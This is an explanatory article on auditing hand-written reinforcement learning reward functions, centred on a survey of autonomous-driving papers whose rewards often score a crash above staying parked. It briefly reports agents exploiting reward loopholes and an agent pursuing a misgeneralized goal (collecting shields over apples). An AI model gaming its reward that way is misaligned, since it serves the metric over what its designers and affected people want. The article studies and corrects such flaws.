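# Audits and sanity checks of published reinforcement learning reward functions

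## What a reward function specifies and what an audit of one tests

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns how to act from a number, called the reward, that it receives after each step. The reward function is the rule that produces this number, and researchers usually write it by hand as a formula with a handful of terms. The program learns to maximize its total reward, whether or not a high total means that the task went well. An auditor checks the reward function, which much writing on the subject takes as given, for mistakes by working out from the formula which outcomes earn higher totals and comparing the result with what people want. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2022) did this for published work on self-driving cars, in a survey of 19 papers.

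### The parts of a reinforcement learning problem

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook (Sutton and Barto, 2018), calls the learner the agent and everything outside it the environment. At each discrete time step, the agent is in some state (for a car, roughly its position, its speed and the traffic around it), takes an action such as braking or steering, and moves to a new state. The reward function assigns a single number to that transition. The agent's policy gives the probability of each available action in every state, and learning consists of changing the policy.

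Many tasks break into separate attempts, or episodes, such as a game of chess, a trip through a maze or a drive across town. An episode ends when it meets a termination condition, for instance arrival or a collision, and no reward comes after that. One complete run, written out as its sequence of states and actions, is a trajectory, with the symbol τ. Its return is the sum of the rewards along the way:

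G(τ) = r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … + r_T

Designers often discount later rewards by a factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that the return becomes r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the eleventh step adds only about 3.5 to the return. Discounting can change which behaviour has the highest return, but the examples here use the plain sum, which is the same as setting γ to 1.

The same policy can produce a good run one day and a bad one the next, because starting points differ and other drivers do unpredictable things. A policy's score is therefore an expected value, the average return over everything that might happen, weighted by how likely each possibility is:

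J(π) = E[G(τ)]

The mean return over many recorded runs is an unbiased estimate of J(π), which nobody can observe directly. Other fields use different names for the same quantities. Control engineers minimise a cost, which is reward multiplied by −1, and utility theorists maximise expected utility. A check that catches errors in a reward function will also catch them in a cost function.

### A reward function is a ranking

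A reward function ranks trajectories by their return, and it ranks gambles over trajectories by their expected return. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*. A safe drive to the destination has a return of 10, staying parked has 0, and a crash has −50. Almost anyone would put the three in that order. But a policy that arrives safely nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox marks that result as a mismatch with the human ordering. Comparing only the three individual trajectories would not have revealed it.

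The reward function and the discount factor determine the whole ranking of trajectories and gambles, regardless of the learning algorithm. Alignment can therefore be defined fairly exactly as the extent to which this ranking matches the one held by the people concerned. Muslimani and colleagues treat alignment as a matter of degree, while Knox reserves "perfectly aligned" for a complete match.

The definition takes for granted that people's preferences have a shape that a sum of rewards can reproduce. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when they do. Four of their conditions are the classical axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

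- Completeness: the person can compare any two gambles, if only to call them equal.
- Transitivity: the preferences do not run in a circle.
- Independence: mixing the same third outcome into both sides of a comparison, with the same probability, does not flip it.
- Continuity: for a good, a middling and a bad outcome, some gamble between the good and the bad is exactly as attractive as the middling one.

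These four conditions guarantee a number for each whole history. Splitting that number into per-step rewards that depend only on the latest transition requires a fifth condition. Putting the same transition in front of any two histories must scale the strength of preference between them by a factor that does not depend on the histories. That factor is the discount, and in the general theorem it may vary between transitions.

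Real preferences can easily violate the fifth condition. Suppose a passenger forgives the first hard stop but not the fifth. A reward computed from the current step can't express that preference unless the state includes a count of hard stops. This makes it hard to write a perfectly aligned reward function, but it matters much less for an audit, which can rely on a few comparisons that nobody disputes.

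### Four reward functions for one small grid

Knox teaches the point with a grid world, a board of cells on which the agent moves one cell at a time until it reaches a goal cell. The designer wants the agent to reach the goal in as little time as possible on average. Suppose the agent starts four moves from the goal, and a move into the outer wall uses a step but leaves it in place. The table gives the undiscounted return of four trajectories under four reward functions. The first three reward functions come from Knox's slides and the last from a maze exercise in Sutton and Barto.

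| Reward function | Straight to the goal (4 steps) | One step away, then to the goal (6 steps) | Two bumps into the wall, then to the goal (6 steps) | Back and forth for 100 steps, no arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 for every step | −4 | −6 | −6 | −100 |
| +1 for a step towards the goal, otherwise 0 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 50 |
| 0 for a step towards the goal, otherwise −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −50 |
| +1 on arrival, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

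Under the first rule, the return is minus the time taken, so the expected return is minus the average time taken, which gives the ranking the designer wanted.

The second rule makes never arriving the best strategy, even though rewarding steps towards the goal looks just as reasonable. Arriving ends the episode and stops the rewards, while an agent that steps forward and back forever collects +1 on every second move, without limit. Even the modest detour in the second column earns more than the direct route.

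The third rule ranks the direct route highest, so a perfect learner would behave well under it. Lower down, the ranking doesn't match what the designer cares about. For example, two six-step runs get different returns. The rule also depends on the designer being right about which moves lead to the goal, and it fails if somebody moves the goal. Errors below the top of the ranking matter in practice because real agents seldom find the best policy and follow worse ones throughout training.

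As for the last rule, it gives a four-step run and a four-thousand-step run the same return. An agent that dawdles has lost nothing.

A small change to the reward values can alter the agent's best behavior or have no effect on it. Doubling every reward in the first row does not change the ranking. Adding 2 to every reward turns −1 per step into +1 per step, so the agent does best by staying out forever. Knox notes that adding a constant is harmless only when all trajectories that can follow from a given state have the same length, which is rarely the case when an episode can end in success or failure.

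Sutton and Barto conclude from such examples that the reward should express what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may find a way to capture them but still lose the game.

### Wrong objective or poor learning

Suppose that a trained car keeps crashing. The reward function may rank crash-prone driving above careful driving, in which case the agent has learned what the function rewards. Or the function may rank careful driving higher, and training failed to find it. Both faults lead to crashes, but they need different repairs. A better algorithm makes the first fault worse because, as Knox and colleagues put it, even perfect optimisation is only as good as the metric it optimises. An audit can tell the two apart by comparing returns. If the crash-prone driving has a higher return than careful driving would have had, the reward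 function is at fault.

Some learning failures look purposeful. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent in a grid world that gave +1 for each apple and −1 for each collision with a monster. Shields protected the agent but earned no reward. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for nearly all of that time. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, although the reward function correctly ranked apples above shields throughout. Lengthening the training episodes to 100 steps, without changing the rewards, fixed the problem. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes the same distinction, dividing misalignment into flawed specifications and unintended goals that happen to fit the training data.

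An audit tests only the problem specification, which consists of the reward formula, the discount factor, the termination conditions and the length of a time step. The auditor also needs a description of two or more trajectories and a human judgement about which is better. They can then calculate each trajectory's return and check whether the reward function ranks the trajectories as the human did. The usual alternative is to train an agent on the reward function and watch what it does. Muslimani and colleagues object that this is resource-intensive and tempts designers to fit the reward function to one algorithm and one environment. Training an agent also mixes up the two faults that an auditor wants to separate.

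This check can prove that a reward function is flawed, since one mismatch is enough, but it cannot prove alignment, because the ranking covers far more trajectories than anyone can check. An agent may also be unable to learn from a reward function that passes. If the reward comes only at the end of a task, for example, the function may rank trajectories perfectly but provide too little feedback for today's algorithms.

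### Why driving is a hard case

Driving involves more than the single quantity that mattered in the grid world. Knox and colleagues list progress to the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. The designer has to turn each of these into a number.

Progress seems the easiest objective to measure, but an obvious measure can give two very different cars the same score. That measure is the share of the route covered in each step, which adds up to 1 over a completed trip. A car that always stops exactly halfway averages 0.5, and so does a car that completes half its trips and never starts the others, yet the survey rates the second as much better for commuting. Legal penalties include fines, lost hours and possibly jail time, with no agreed way to convert between them. A driver who brakes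 late but safely can frighten passengers without affecting any collision count. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) suggests asking why each objective matters until only fundamental ones remain, so that "avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time", which a clock can measure. Its example for collisions is rougher, because it uses peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), and a hard stop that prevents a collision would increase both.

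A reward function must then combine the attributes into one total. The common method is a weighted sum, but Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that this loses the order of priority among safety, efficiency and comfort. They also point out that under a strict order of priority, a car that puts any gain in clearance above any amount of progress may stand still. Knox and colleagues raise the idea of pricing everything in money, which would remove the need for weights. Some of these prices already exist. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

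There is also no agreement on whose ranking should count. Passengers, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists and people who live along the road all have a stake, and the right balance among them may differ by region. In 2022, Knox and colleagues had found no research on how to measure how well a finished reward function fits those interests. Having a language model write the reward function has not solved the problem. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, asked Gemini 3 to write reward functions for highway driving, insulin dosing and pandemic lockdown rules. Reward functions written from an extremely detailed description of the objective were often no better aligned than those written with no description of it.

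The last difficulty is delay. Much of a drive's value becomes clear only at the end, and a ten-minute drive with ten steps per second has 6,000 steps to divide the credit among. Designers are therefore tempted to add hints along the way, such as a bonus for keeping near the centre of the lane. These hints are called shaping reward, and they guide learning towards the outcomes people want. The true reward is the part of a reward function that measures those outcomes. The +1 for each step towards the goal in the grid world was all shaping. In driving, the two are often hard to tell apart because nobody has written down the true reward.

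## The survey of 19 driving papers and its eight checks

Knox and colleagues examined how published research had handled these difficulties. Four of the five authors worked for Bosch, which supplies parts and software to carmakers, and they ran the project with a research group at the University of Texas at Austin. The team collected every paper on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving that they could find in the leading robotics and machine learning conferences and journals. They found 13 and added six from respected venues more focused on driving. The 19 papers date from 2017 to 2020, nine of them from 2019.

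### Choosing and reconstructing the reward functions

Knox and colleagues chose 10 of the 19 papers as focus papers, a choice they describe as arbitrary. They tried to recover the complete problem specification for each one and wrote to its authors when the publication didn't include all of it.

The survey's appendix describes all ten in the same format. Each entry gives the reward function, usually as a list of weighted attributes to add up, followed by the length of a time step, the discount factor, any time limit and the events that end an episode. A dagger marks information that came from correspondence. The shared format lets readers compare papers that used different notation and recalculate any of the survey's results.

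Knox and colleagues read the reward functions in the other nine papers closely but did not seek out missing details, because the pattern in the ten focus papers was already so consistent. Findings that need only a reading of the formula, such as the presence of shaping reward in 13 papers, therefore cover all 19, while those that require a calculated return cover only the focus papers.

### The eight checks

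| Check | What the auditor looks for | Proposed remedy | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe reward shaping | Terms that guide behaviour instead of measuring outcomes, with no guarantee that they are harmless | Define true and shaping reward separately and report both returns; use a shaping method known to be safe, or remove the shaping | Failure |
| 2. Mismatched preference orderings | Two trajectories that people agree on and the reward function ranks the other way | Change the reward function to match the consensus | Failure |
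| 3. Undesired risk tolerance | An indifference point (the chance of success at which a risky drive is worth exactly as much as staying parked) that people would find too lax | Match the risk tolerance to a level derived from people | Failure |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | A pattern of bad behaviour in a trained agent that raises its return | Stop rewarding the behaviour | Failure |
| 5. Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but have no term | Add the terms | Failure in the journal version, warning in the preprint |
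| 6. Redundant attributes | Two or more terms that measure the same outcome | Remove the overlap | Warning |
| 7. Trial-and-error reward design | Adjustments to the reward function made to improve an agent's performance | Use observed behaviour only to measure outcomes better, or to tune a separate shaping reward | Warning |
| 8. Incomplete problem specification | No statement of the reward function, discount factor, termination conditions or step length | Publish all of them, with the reasons for choosing them | Warning |

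A failure means the reward function has a fault, while a warning means somebody should look further. In the March 2022 preprint, Knox and colleagues classed four of the eight checks as failures and four as warnings, with missing attributes among the warnings. For the journal version, they reclassified missing attributes as a failure, making five failures and three warnings, and added a verdict on all ten focus papers.

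The move makes sense because a reward function with no term for an outcome doesn't account for that outcome, whatever the designer intended. A function with overlapping terms or an incomplete description may still rank every trajectory correctly. But the move also puts one of the most subjective checks among the definite faults, because someone has to decide which outcomes to include.

The checks overlap. For instance, a loophole usually means that the reward function ranks a pair of trajectories in the wrong order, which the second check could also have caught. The checks differ more in the evidence they require. The second and third require arithmetic, the fourth requires watching a trained agent, and the seventh requires the designers to have described how they worked. All eight groups that described this had tuned their reward functions by trial and error.

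Most of the checks apply to any finished reward function, including one learned from human demonstrations or preferences. Knox and colleagues make an exception for the seventh, but they add that a learned function can overfit in much the same way as a hand-tuned one.

### Three reward functions in full

The shortest of the ten comes from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues, about crossing intersections where the car cannot see all of the traffic:

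r = −0.01 − 10 × [collision] + 1 × [arrival]

Each bracket equals 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise. A time step lasts 0.2 seconds, although the agent can hold some actions for two, four or eight steps. The discount factor is 0.99. An episode ends when the car arrives, collides or runs out of time. The time limit is 20 seconds at an open intersection and 60 seconds at an occluded one. A waiting car loses 0.05 points a second, so over the full 20 seconds it loses 1 point, which is what it would have gained by arriving. Every term measures an outcome (time, collisions or arrival) rather than how the car drives.

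CARLA is an open-source simulator of city driving, and much of the later research in the sample uses it. The 2017 paper that introduced it included a reinforcement learning agent with this reward function:

r = Δd + 0.05 Δv − 0.00002 Δc − 2 Δs − 2 Δo

The symbol Δ stands for the change since the previous step. The quantities are the distance in metres covered along the shortest route (d), the speed in km/h (v), the collision damage (c), and the shares of the car's footprint over the sidewalk (s) and the opposite lane (o). An episode ends when the car arrives, collides, or has used the time the shortest route would take at 10 km/h.

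When a reward function rewards changes in a quantity, the undiscounted sum of those rewards depends only on the difference between the quantity's first and last values. A car that accelerates from rest to 60 km/h and then stops again gains nothing overall from the speed term. A car that drives fully onto the sidewalk loses 2 points but regains them when it returns to the road, however long it was on the sidewalk. Without discounting, the formula therefore penalises driving on the sidewalk only if the trip ends there.

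The collision term c appears to measure impulse, rather than being a fraction between 0 and 1 as Knox and colleagues assumed. Under their reading, wrecking the car would subtract 0.00002 points, the same amount it gains by moving forward a fiftieth of a millimetre. The *Measurements* page of the CARLA simulator's documentation defines collision intensity as an accumulated impulse in kg·m/s, roughly the car's mass times its sudden change of speed. The settings that the CARLA team released with its trained agent apply the weight of 0.00002 to this quantity, in older units that make the number 100 times larger.

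By a rough estimate, a 1,500 kg car that stops dead from 60 km/h would then lose about 50 points. It earns that many by driving 50 metres, so the penalty is far from negligible. But the penalty is still small compared with the 500 points for driving half of the one-kilometre route that Knox and colleagues assumed, so the correction doesn't change their verdict on this reward function.

The third example was written for a busy roundabout in the same simulator. Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019), in *Model-free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Urban Autonomous Driving*, placed 100 other vehicles on the map, nearly half of them around the roundabout, and used five terms:

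r = min(v, 10 − v) − 0.5 α² − 10 × [collision] − 1 × [out of lane] − 0.1

Here v is the speed in metres per second and α the steering angle in radians. The first term rises with speed up to 5 m/s, then falls, turning negative above 10 m/s. The car counts as out of its lane when it is more than 2 metres from the line of its route. Chen and colleagues added the constant −0.1 to discourage standing still. They also tried a lane penalty that grew with distance, but the fixed one worked better.

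The simulator calculates this reward every 0.1 seconds, but the agent picks a new action only every 0.4 seconds and receives the sum of four rewards when it does. The discount factor of 0.99 applies once per decision. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, collides or leaves the lane, or after 50 seconds.

Standardizing the formulas also meant tidying them. Chen and colleagues describe their steering term as a penalty but published it as 0.5 α², without a minus sign. Anyone who copied that formula literally would reward the car for turning the wheel. The survey's version has the minus sign.

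### The other seven

The remaining focus papers, whose first authors are Cai, Huegle, Jaritz, Liang, Min, Toromanoff and Wang, cover driving settings from a racing game to city streets. In the table, a dagger marks a value that Knox and colleagues learned from that paper's authors.

| Paper and task | Terms of the reward function | Discount factor | Step length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai 2019, driving through a crowd | −0.1 per step; −0.1 for any acceleration; −1,000 × (v² + 0.5) for hitting a pedestrian or obstacle at speed v | 1† | 0.1 s |
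| Huegle 2019, choosing lanes | +1 per step; a deduction for the relative gap between actual and desired speed; −0.01 per lane change | 0.99† | 2 s |
| Jaritz 2018, racing game | Speed × (cosine of the heading error − distance from the middle of the road), one of four versions tested | 0.99† | 0.033 s† |
| Liang 2018, city driving in CARLA | Speed, with limits; a penalty for steering against the route command; −100 for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian, −50 for anything else; −100 on the sidewalk; −100 in the opposite lane | 0.9 | 0.1 s |
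| Min 2019, highway | (v − 40)/40 for speeds of 40 to 80 km/h; +0.5 per vehicle overtaken; −0.25 per lane change; −10 for a collision | 0.99 | One simulator frame, duration unknown |
| Toromanoff 2020, city driving in CARLA | Up to 1 for matching a desired speed; deductions of up to 0.5 each for distance from a planned path and for heading error; −1 when the episode ends | 0.99† | 0.1 s |
| Wang 2020, city driving in CARLA | At the end: +100 for arrival, −50 for a collision or running out of time, −10 for a red light, −1 for the wrong lane. Before that: a score for matching a target speed, covering distance and keeping away from other vehicles | 0.99 | About 1 s |

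How much a penalty matters depends on its size relative to the other rewards. Min's group and Isele's group both deduct 10 points for a collision. That is ten times the reward for a completed trip in Isele's system, but Min's car earns 10 points in ten frames at top speed, which is a third of a second if the simulator runs at 30 frames per second.

Two of the ten reward functions have no collision term. In the racing game, the episode ends when the car leaves the road or stops making progress, and in Huegle's task a collision appears to be impossible. The reward function from Toromanoff's group subtracts one point for a collision, the same penalty as for straying from the path or running a red light.

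Toromanoff's desired speed is also unusual because fixed rules set it according to nearby traffic lights and obstacles, using information the car does not have after training. Knox and colleagues call this reward function "somewhat supervisory" because it teaches the car a target speed and a path that it has not worked out for itself.

### What the papers left unstated

An auditor can run three of the eight checks just by reading a paper. The quickest is checking whether it states its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and step length. Of the ten focus papers, only the one by Liang and colleagues described all four thoroughly. Knox and colleagues had to ask about the other nine by correspondence.

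The amount of missing information varied. Isele's paper omitted little besides the discount factor. This was the most common omission, and seven of the ten discount factors came from correspondence. Cai's paper left out several details, including the unit of speed in the collision penalty. Since the penalty grows with the square of the speed, using km/h instead of m/s would make the speed-dependent part 13 times too large. Toromanoff's group explained that no training episode ended in success. The car kept driving along a generated route until something went wrong.

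Some questions stayed open even after the authors replied. The CARLA paper's first author could only say that the discount factor was probably 0.99, the usual value for that learning algorithm, and the CARLA team's released settings do not include it. Min's first author did not know how much simulated time one frame represented and no longer had access to the route's length, so Knox and colleagues assumed 30 frames per second and one kilometre.

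These details can change what a reward function means. In Chen's formula, the car earns points for speed every 0.1 seconds but is penalized only once for a collision. At 5 m/s it earns 49 points a second, so the collision penalty of 10 cancels the points from about a fifth of a second of good driving. The formula doesn't specify this timing, and a reader who assumed one reward per decision, every 0.4 seconds, would think the penalty four times as heavy.

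Knox and colleagues suspect that papers with incomplete specifications also tend to have worse reward functions, but say that nobody has tested this. Their own sample doesn't support it. Seven of the nine reward functions rank a crash above staying parked, including Liang's, the only one that is fully specified. The two that get the order right are both incompletely specified. Nine papers, only one of them complete, are too few to confirm or refute the suspicion. A stronger reason for full reporting is that other people can't calculate a return without it. Knox and colleagues add that writing out the full specification, with reasons, may show designers a problem they had missed.

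### Missing and redundant attributes

To look for missing attributes, an auditor needs a list of what a reward function should include, and there is no agreed list for driving. Knox and colleagues used their own list of driving objectives and assumed for this check that it was complete. All ten reward functions lacked at least one item on it. They most often included time, collisions and progress to the destination, and Isele's formula consists of exactly these three.

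The verdict depends on how generously the reader interprets a formula. The reward function from Cai's group penalises time and acceleration, which together might roughly stand in for fuel use. Acceleration also partly reflects passenger comfort, but it doesn't capture jerk or the fright of late braking. Knox and colleagues describe the whole exercise as highly subjective.

Even so, a more lenient auditor would probably reach much the same result. None of the ten formulas has a term for fuel, wear or pollution, so the reward functions are incomplete if those objectives count at all. Ignoring tyre wear seems fair in a research prototype that only has to cross one intersection, but the omission of passenger comfort is harder to excuse. Rewarding progress without a term for comfort gives the car an incentive to accelerate and brake as hard as the simulator allows.

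The obvious remedy is to add the missing terms. For cases where there are too many to list, Amodei and colleagues had already proposed penalising the agent for its overall impact on its surroundings. Knox and colleagues point out that such a penalty can cause the same problems as shaping reward.

Redundant attributes are the opposite problem. The survey's example is a reward function with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs. Both penalties apply to a dented bumper, so the reward function counts the same damage twice. Deleting either penalty would lose something, though, because the collision penalty also covers injuries and damage to other people's property, and the repair penalty also discourages driving that wears out the car.

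Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into three parts: harm to people and animals, harm to other objects, and repairs to the car itself. The designer can then drop the third part, because the repair penalty already includes it.

The example is hypothetical, and the survey doesn't count redundant attributes among the ten focus papers, but candidates are easy to find. Min's formula rewards both speed and overtaking, and a fast car on a busy highway will earn both rewards. Chen's penalizes both collisions and leaving the lane, and a single crash can trigger both penalties. Whether the overlap does any harm depends on the total weight, which may be sensible until a designer adjusts one term and forgets the other. A warning therefore seems the right status for this check.

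### How far the sample reaches

Nineteen papers is a small sample, and the calculations use nine or ten of them. Half of the focus papers use CARLA, so they share a simulator and some of its conventions. For example, both the original CARLA paper and Liang's penalize overlapping the sidewalk and the opposite lane. Because of these similarities, the focus papers provide less evidence than the same number of independent papers would.

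The focus papers may also differ from the rest. Knox and colleagues are confident that eight of the ten contain shaping, compared with five of the other nine. Counting two doubtful cases nearly closes the gap. One of these is hard to classify because it rewards keeping to the right-hand lane, which is a hint about driving style in some US states and a legal duty in others.

All ten focus papers describe research in simulators or games, so they provide little evidence about the reward functions that companies use in cars on public roads, if those companies use reinforcement learning at all. A researcher who wants to show that an algorithm can learn to cross a roundabout may care less about the exact penalty for a collision than a manufacturer would.

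Research practice has also changed. *CaRL* (2025) criticises popular reward functions that score a car against a simple rule-based planner, because the car then earns full marks for copying the planner's mistakes. It instead proposes rewarding only the share of the route completed. A collision ends the episode, and the car earns less while it is breaking a softer rule such as the speed limit. An auditor who looked only for a collision penalty would find none, even though a car that crashes loses the reward it could have earned on the rest of the route. A check for missing attributes therefore has to cover the whole problem specification.

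Knox and colleagues call the papers they criticise "excellent in many regards" and say they are not offering a general survey of the field or a solution to reward design. They believe the same faults are common outside driving, based on anecdote and informal conversations with other researchers. To calculate returns, they had to make assumptions about route lengths, speeds and what a successful drive looks like. They list these assumptions for each paper and invite readers to substitute their own, which they expect to change the numbers but not the qualitative results.

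## Testing whether a reward function ranks a crash above staying parked

The second of the eight checks looks for mismatched preference orderings and requires only a few lines of arithmetic to compare two drives. Knox illustrates it with a toy car that earns +1 for each of four steps of progress and −1 for then crashing, for a total of +3. A car that stays parked earns 0, so the reward function ranks the crash above staying parked. Most of the published reward functions that could be tested this way do the same.

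### How the test works

The auditor starts by choosing two trajectories that everyone concerned would put in the same order. The next step is to estimate the return of each from the published formula, writing down whatever assumptions that takes about route length, speed and the length of a time step. Then the auditor compares the two returns. Knox and colleagues state the requirement as

τA ≺ τB ⇔ G(τA) < G(τB)

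where ≺ means "is less preferred than".

People find it hard to give drives numerical scores that satisfy utility theory, but they can often say easily which of two drives is better. Knox and colleagues chose a pair that should be easy to rank. In the crash trajectory, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the idle trajectory, it stays parked. They presume that, except in unusual circumstances, any appropriate group of stakeholders would prefer the idle trajectory.

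A short description of each trajectory, such as "half a kilometre at 60 km/h, then a collision", can stand in for a full record of states and actions when calculating the return, because the terms in these formulas mostly depend on the distance covered, the time taken and a few events.

One contradiction proves a flaw, but the gap between the two returns doesn't measure how bad it is, because rescaling every reward changes the gap and not the ranking. Knox and colleagues take severity from the human side instead: a mismatch is worse when people strongly prefer the trajectory with the lower return. (Muslimani and colleagues later turned comparisons of this kind into a score over many rankings at once.)

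### The CARLA agent

*CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) uses a reward function with five terms. To calculate returns, Knox and colleagues assume a 1 km route, a speed of 60 km/h, and a crash that does the maximum damage and leaves the car entirely in the opposite lane.

| Term | Crash halfway | Idle | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress, 1 per metre | 500 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Speed gained, 0.05 per km/h | 3 | 0 | 3 |
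| Collision damage, on a scale from 0 to 1 | −0.00002 | 0 | 0 |
| Overlap with the sidewalk | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overlap with the opposite lane | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Return | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |

Progress accounts for nearly all of the 501 points. The collision penalty would have to exceed about 501 for the crash to rank below staying parked.

The damage figure is doubtful, since a hard crash probably subtracts about 50 points, but that is still only a tenth of what the test requires. Each metre driven adds a point, so a 50-point penalty ranks a crash below staying parked only if it happens in the first 50 metres or so. In the town where the agent trained, routes averaged 200 metres for the easiest task and 770 for the hardest, so a crash halfway along one would come well after that. In the smaller test town, the easiest routes averaged 100 metres, and a crash halfway along one would score about the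 same as staying parked. The idle score is more certain because, according to CARLA's documentation, the simulator records no collision for a car moving slower than 1 km/h, so a parked car keeps its 0 even if another vehicle hits it.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues suggest that "the large negative reward" may explain why the agent hit a pedestrian only once every 17.8 km in its training conditions. But the reward formula applies a single weight to all collision damage, and the same agent hit a static object every 0.42 km.

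Shi and Knox give the general form of the 501-point calculation. They add up each term over a trajectory before applying the weights, so that any ranked pair becomes an inequality. Write w_d, w_v, w_c and w_o for the weights on progress, speed, damage and the opposite lane. Ranking idle above the crash then requires

500 w_d + 60 w_v + w_c + w_o < 0

and ranking success above idle requires 1,000 w_d + 60 w_v > 0. Plenty of weights satisfy both, including the published ones with w_c changed to −600. CARLA's terms can therefore express the right order for these three drives, and the fault lies in the weights.

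### The roundabout agent

Knox and colleagues assume that the car in Chen and colleagues' roundabout task drives at a constant 5 m/s, the speed that earns the most reward. They set the route at 125 metres, which takes 25 seconds, half of the time limit. The car receives a reward ten times a second, made up of 5 points for its speed minus a constant 0.1.

- Success: 250 × 4.9 = 1,225
- Crash: 125 × 4.9 − 10 for the collision − 1 for leaving the lane = 601.5
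- Idle: 500 × (−0.1) = −50

The speed term adds 625 points to the crash return. If nothing else changed, the collision penalty would have to exceed 661.5, about 66 times its published value, for the crash to score below staying parked.

The constant, meant to discourage standing still, also makes the reward function rank an immediate crash above staying parked. A parked car loses 50 points to the constant over a full 50 seconds, while a car that crashed in its first instant would lose only about 11. Dropping the constant would fix this comparison but not the original one, because the halfway crash would still score 614 and the parked car would score 0.

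### All nine reward functions

Knox and colleagues could run the test on nine of the ten focus papers, but not on Huegle's, where collisions appear to be impossible. Idling scores zero or close to it in most of the nine. The main exception is the two-layer driving system in *Learning hierarchical behavior and motion planning for autonomous driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020), where idling scores −3,711.

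The last column of the table, an additional calculation, gives the distance a car must cover before a crash scores more than idling, with the other assumptions unchanged.

| Reward function | Crash | Idle | Success | Distance before a crash outscores idling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai 2019, crowd | −2,342 (printed as −515.7) | −120 | −31.4 | Never |
| Isele 2018, intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | Never |
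| Chen and colleagues, roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 | Any |
| Dosovitskiy and colleagues, city | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | Any, or about 50 m with the larger damage figure |
| Jaritz 2018, racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 | Any |
| Liang 2018, city | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 | 31 m |
| Min 2019, highway | 667 (printed as 673.9) | 0 | 1,354 (printed as 1,357.9) | 7 m |
| Toromanoff 2020, city | 599 | 25 | 1,200 | 22 m |
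| Wang and colleagues, city | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 | Any |

Three of the survey's printed returns do not follow from the terms listed beside them. The crash return for Cai's paper, printed as −515.7, leaves out the part of the collision penalty that grows with speed. Knox and colleagues evidently had the right value, −2,342, at some point, because it matches the crash risk they later derive for that paper. The other two errors are in Min's returns and are about 1 per cent or less. None of the three affects a ranking.

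Seven of the nine reward functions rank the crash above staying parked. One of the seven comes from a racing game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be judged by real-world safety standards, and excluding it leaves six of eight. They also read the formulas in the nine papers outside the focus group and expect a similar proportion to fail.

In six of the seven failures, the crash return lies 47 to 51 per cent of the way from the idle return to the success return. These functions reward every metre or second of driving and apply a fixed penalty for a collision, so the reward from any drive of reasonable length outweighs the penalty. Rewarding speed is equivalent to rewarding distance, because speed added up over time is distance. Neither of the two functions that pass rewards driving itself. Cai's contains only penalties, and Isele's only positive term is the point for arriving.

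The racing game's reward also has a flaw that the designers could fix only by adding a term, not by changing the weights. The reward is essentially speed, with no term for a crash. A positive weight on speed ranks both success and a crash above staying parked, and a negative weight ranks both below it.

A larger penalty may not be enough either. *Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a CARLA agent that loses 200 points for a collision, 20 times as many as Chen's, but still earns a reward equal to its speed in m/s at every step. At 8 m/s, the fastest it can go without a speeding penalty, it gains 7.9 points a step on a straight road. It can therefore make up for colliding and leaving the lane in 26 steps, or 2.6 seconds of driving if a step lasts 0.1 seconds, as is usual in CARLA.

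*Efficient and Generalized end-to-end Autonomous Driving System with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reuses this formula and subtracts another 200 points whenever the time to a collision ahead falls below a threshold. One second of such warnings would subtract 2,000 points, which the car would need about 25 seconds of good driving to regain. A collision from the side might trigger no warning, so the test result would depend on the kind of crash the auditor chose. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists collision penalties and speed terms, both part of this formula, among the most frequently used rewards in CARLA research.

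### How much depends on the assumptions

Knox and colleagues expect other reasonable assumptions to change the numbers but not the qualitative results. This holds for most of the table, but not all of it.

The assumed route length matters least. The audit uses 1 km where the real length can't be worked out, but a drive that ends in a crash outscores staying parked after at most 31 metres, or about 50 metres in CARLA's case. If Min's simulator ran at 10 frames per second instead of the assumed 30, the distance would rise only from 7 metres to 22.

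The assumption that the car always travels at the most rewarding speed raises the crash return only slightly. If Chen's car drove at half the speed, it would earn about half as much per step for twice as many steps, and the crash return would fall from 601.5 to 589.

Nearly all of the papers discount later rewards, but Knox and colleagues compare returns without discounting. They reason that researchers generally consider undiscounted returns correct for tasks that end, and that the papers discount mainly to help the learning algorithm. Discounting shrinks late penalties as well as late rewards, so comparing a crash with staying parked under discounting requires a separate calculation.

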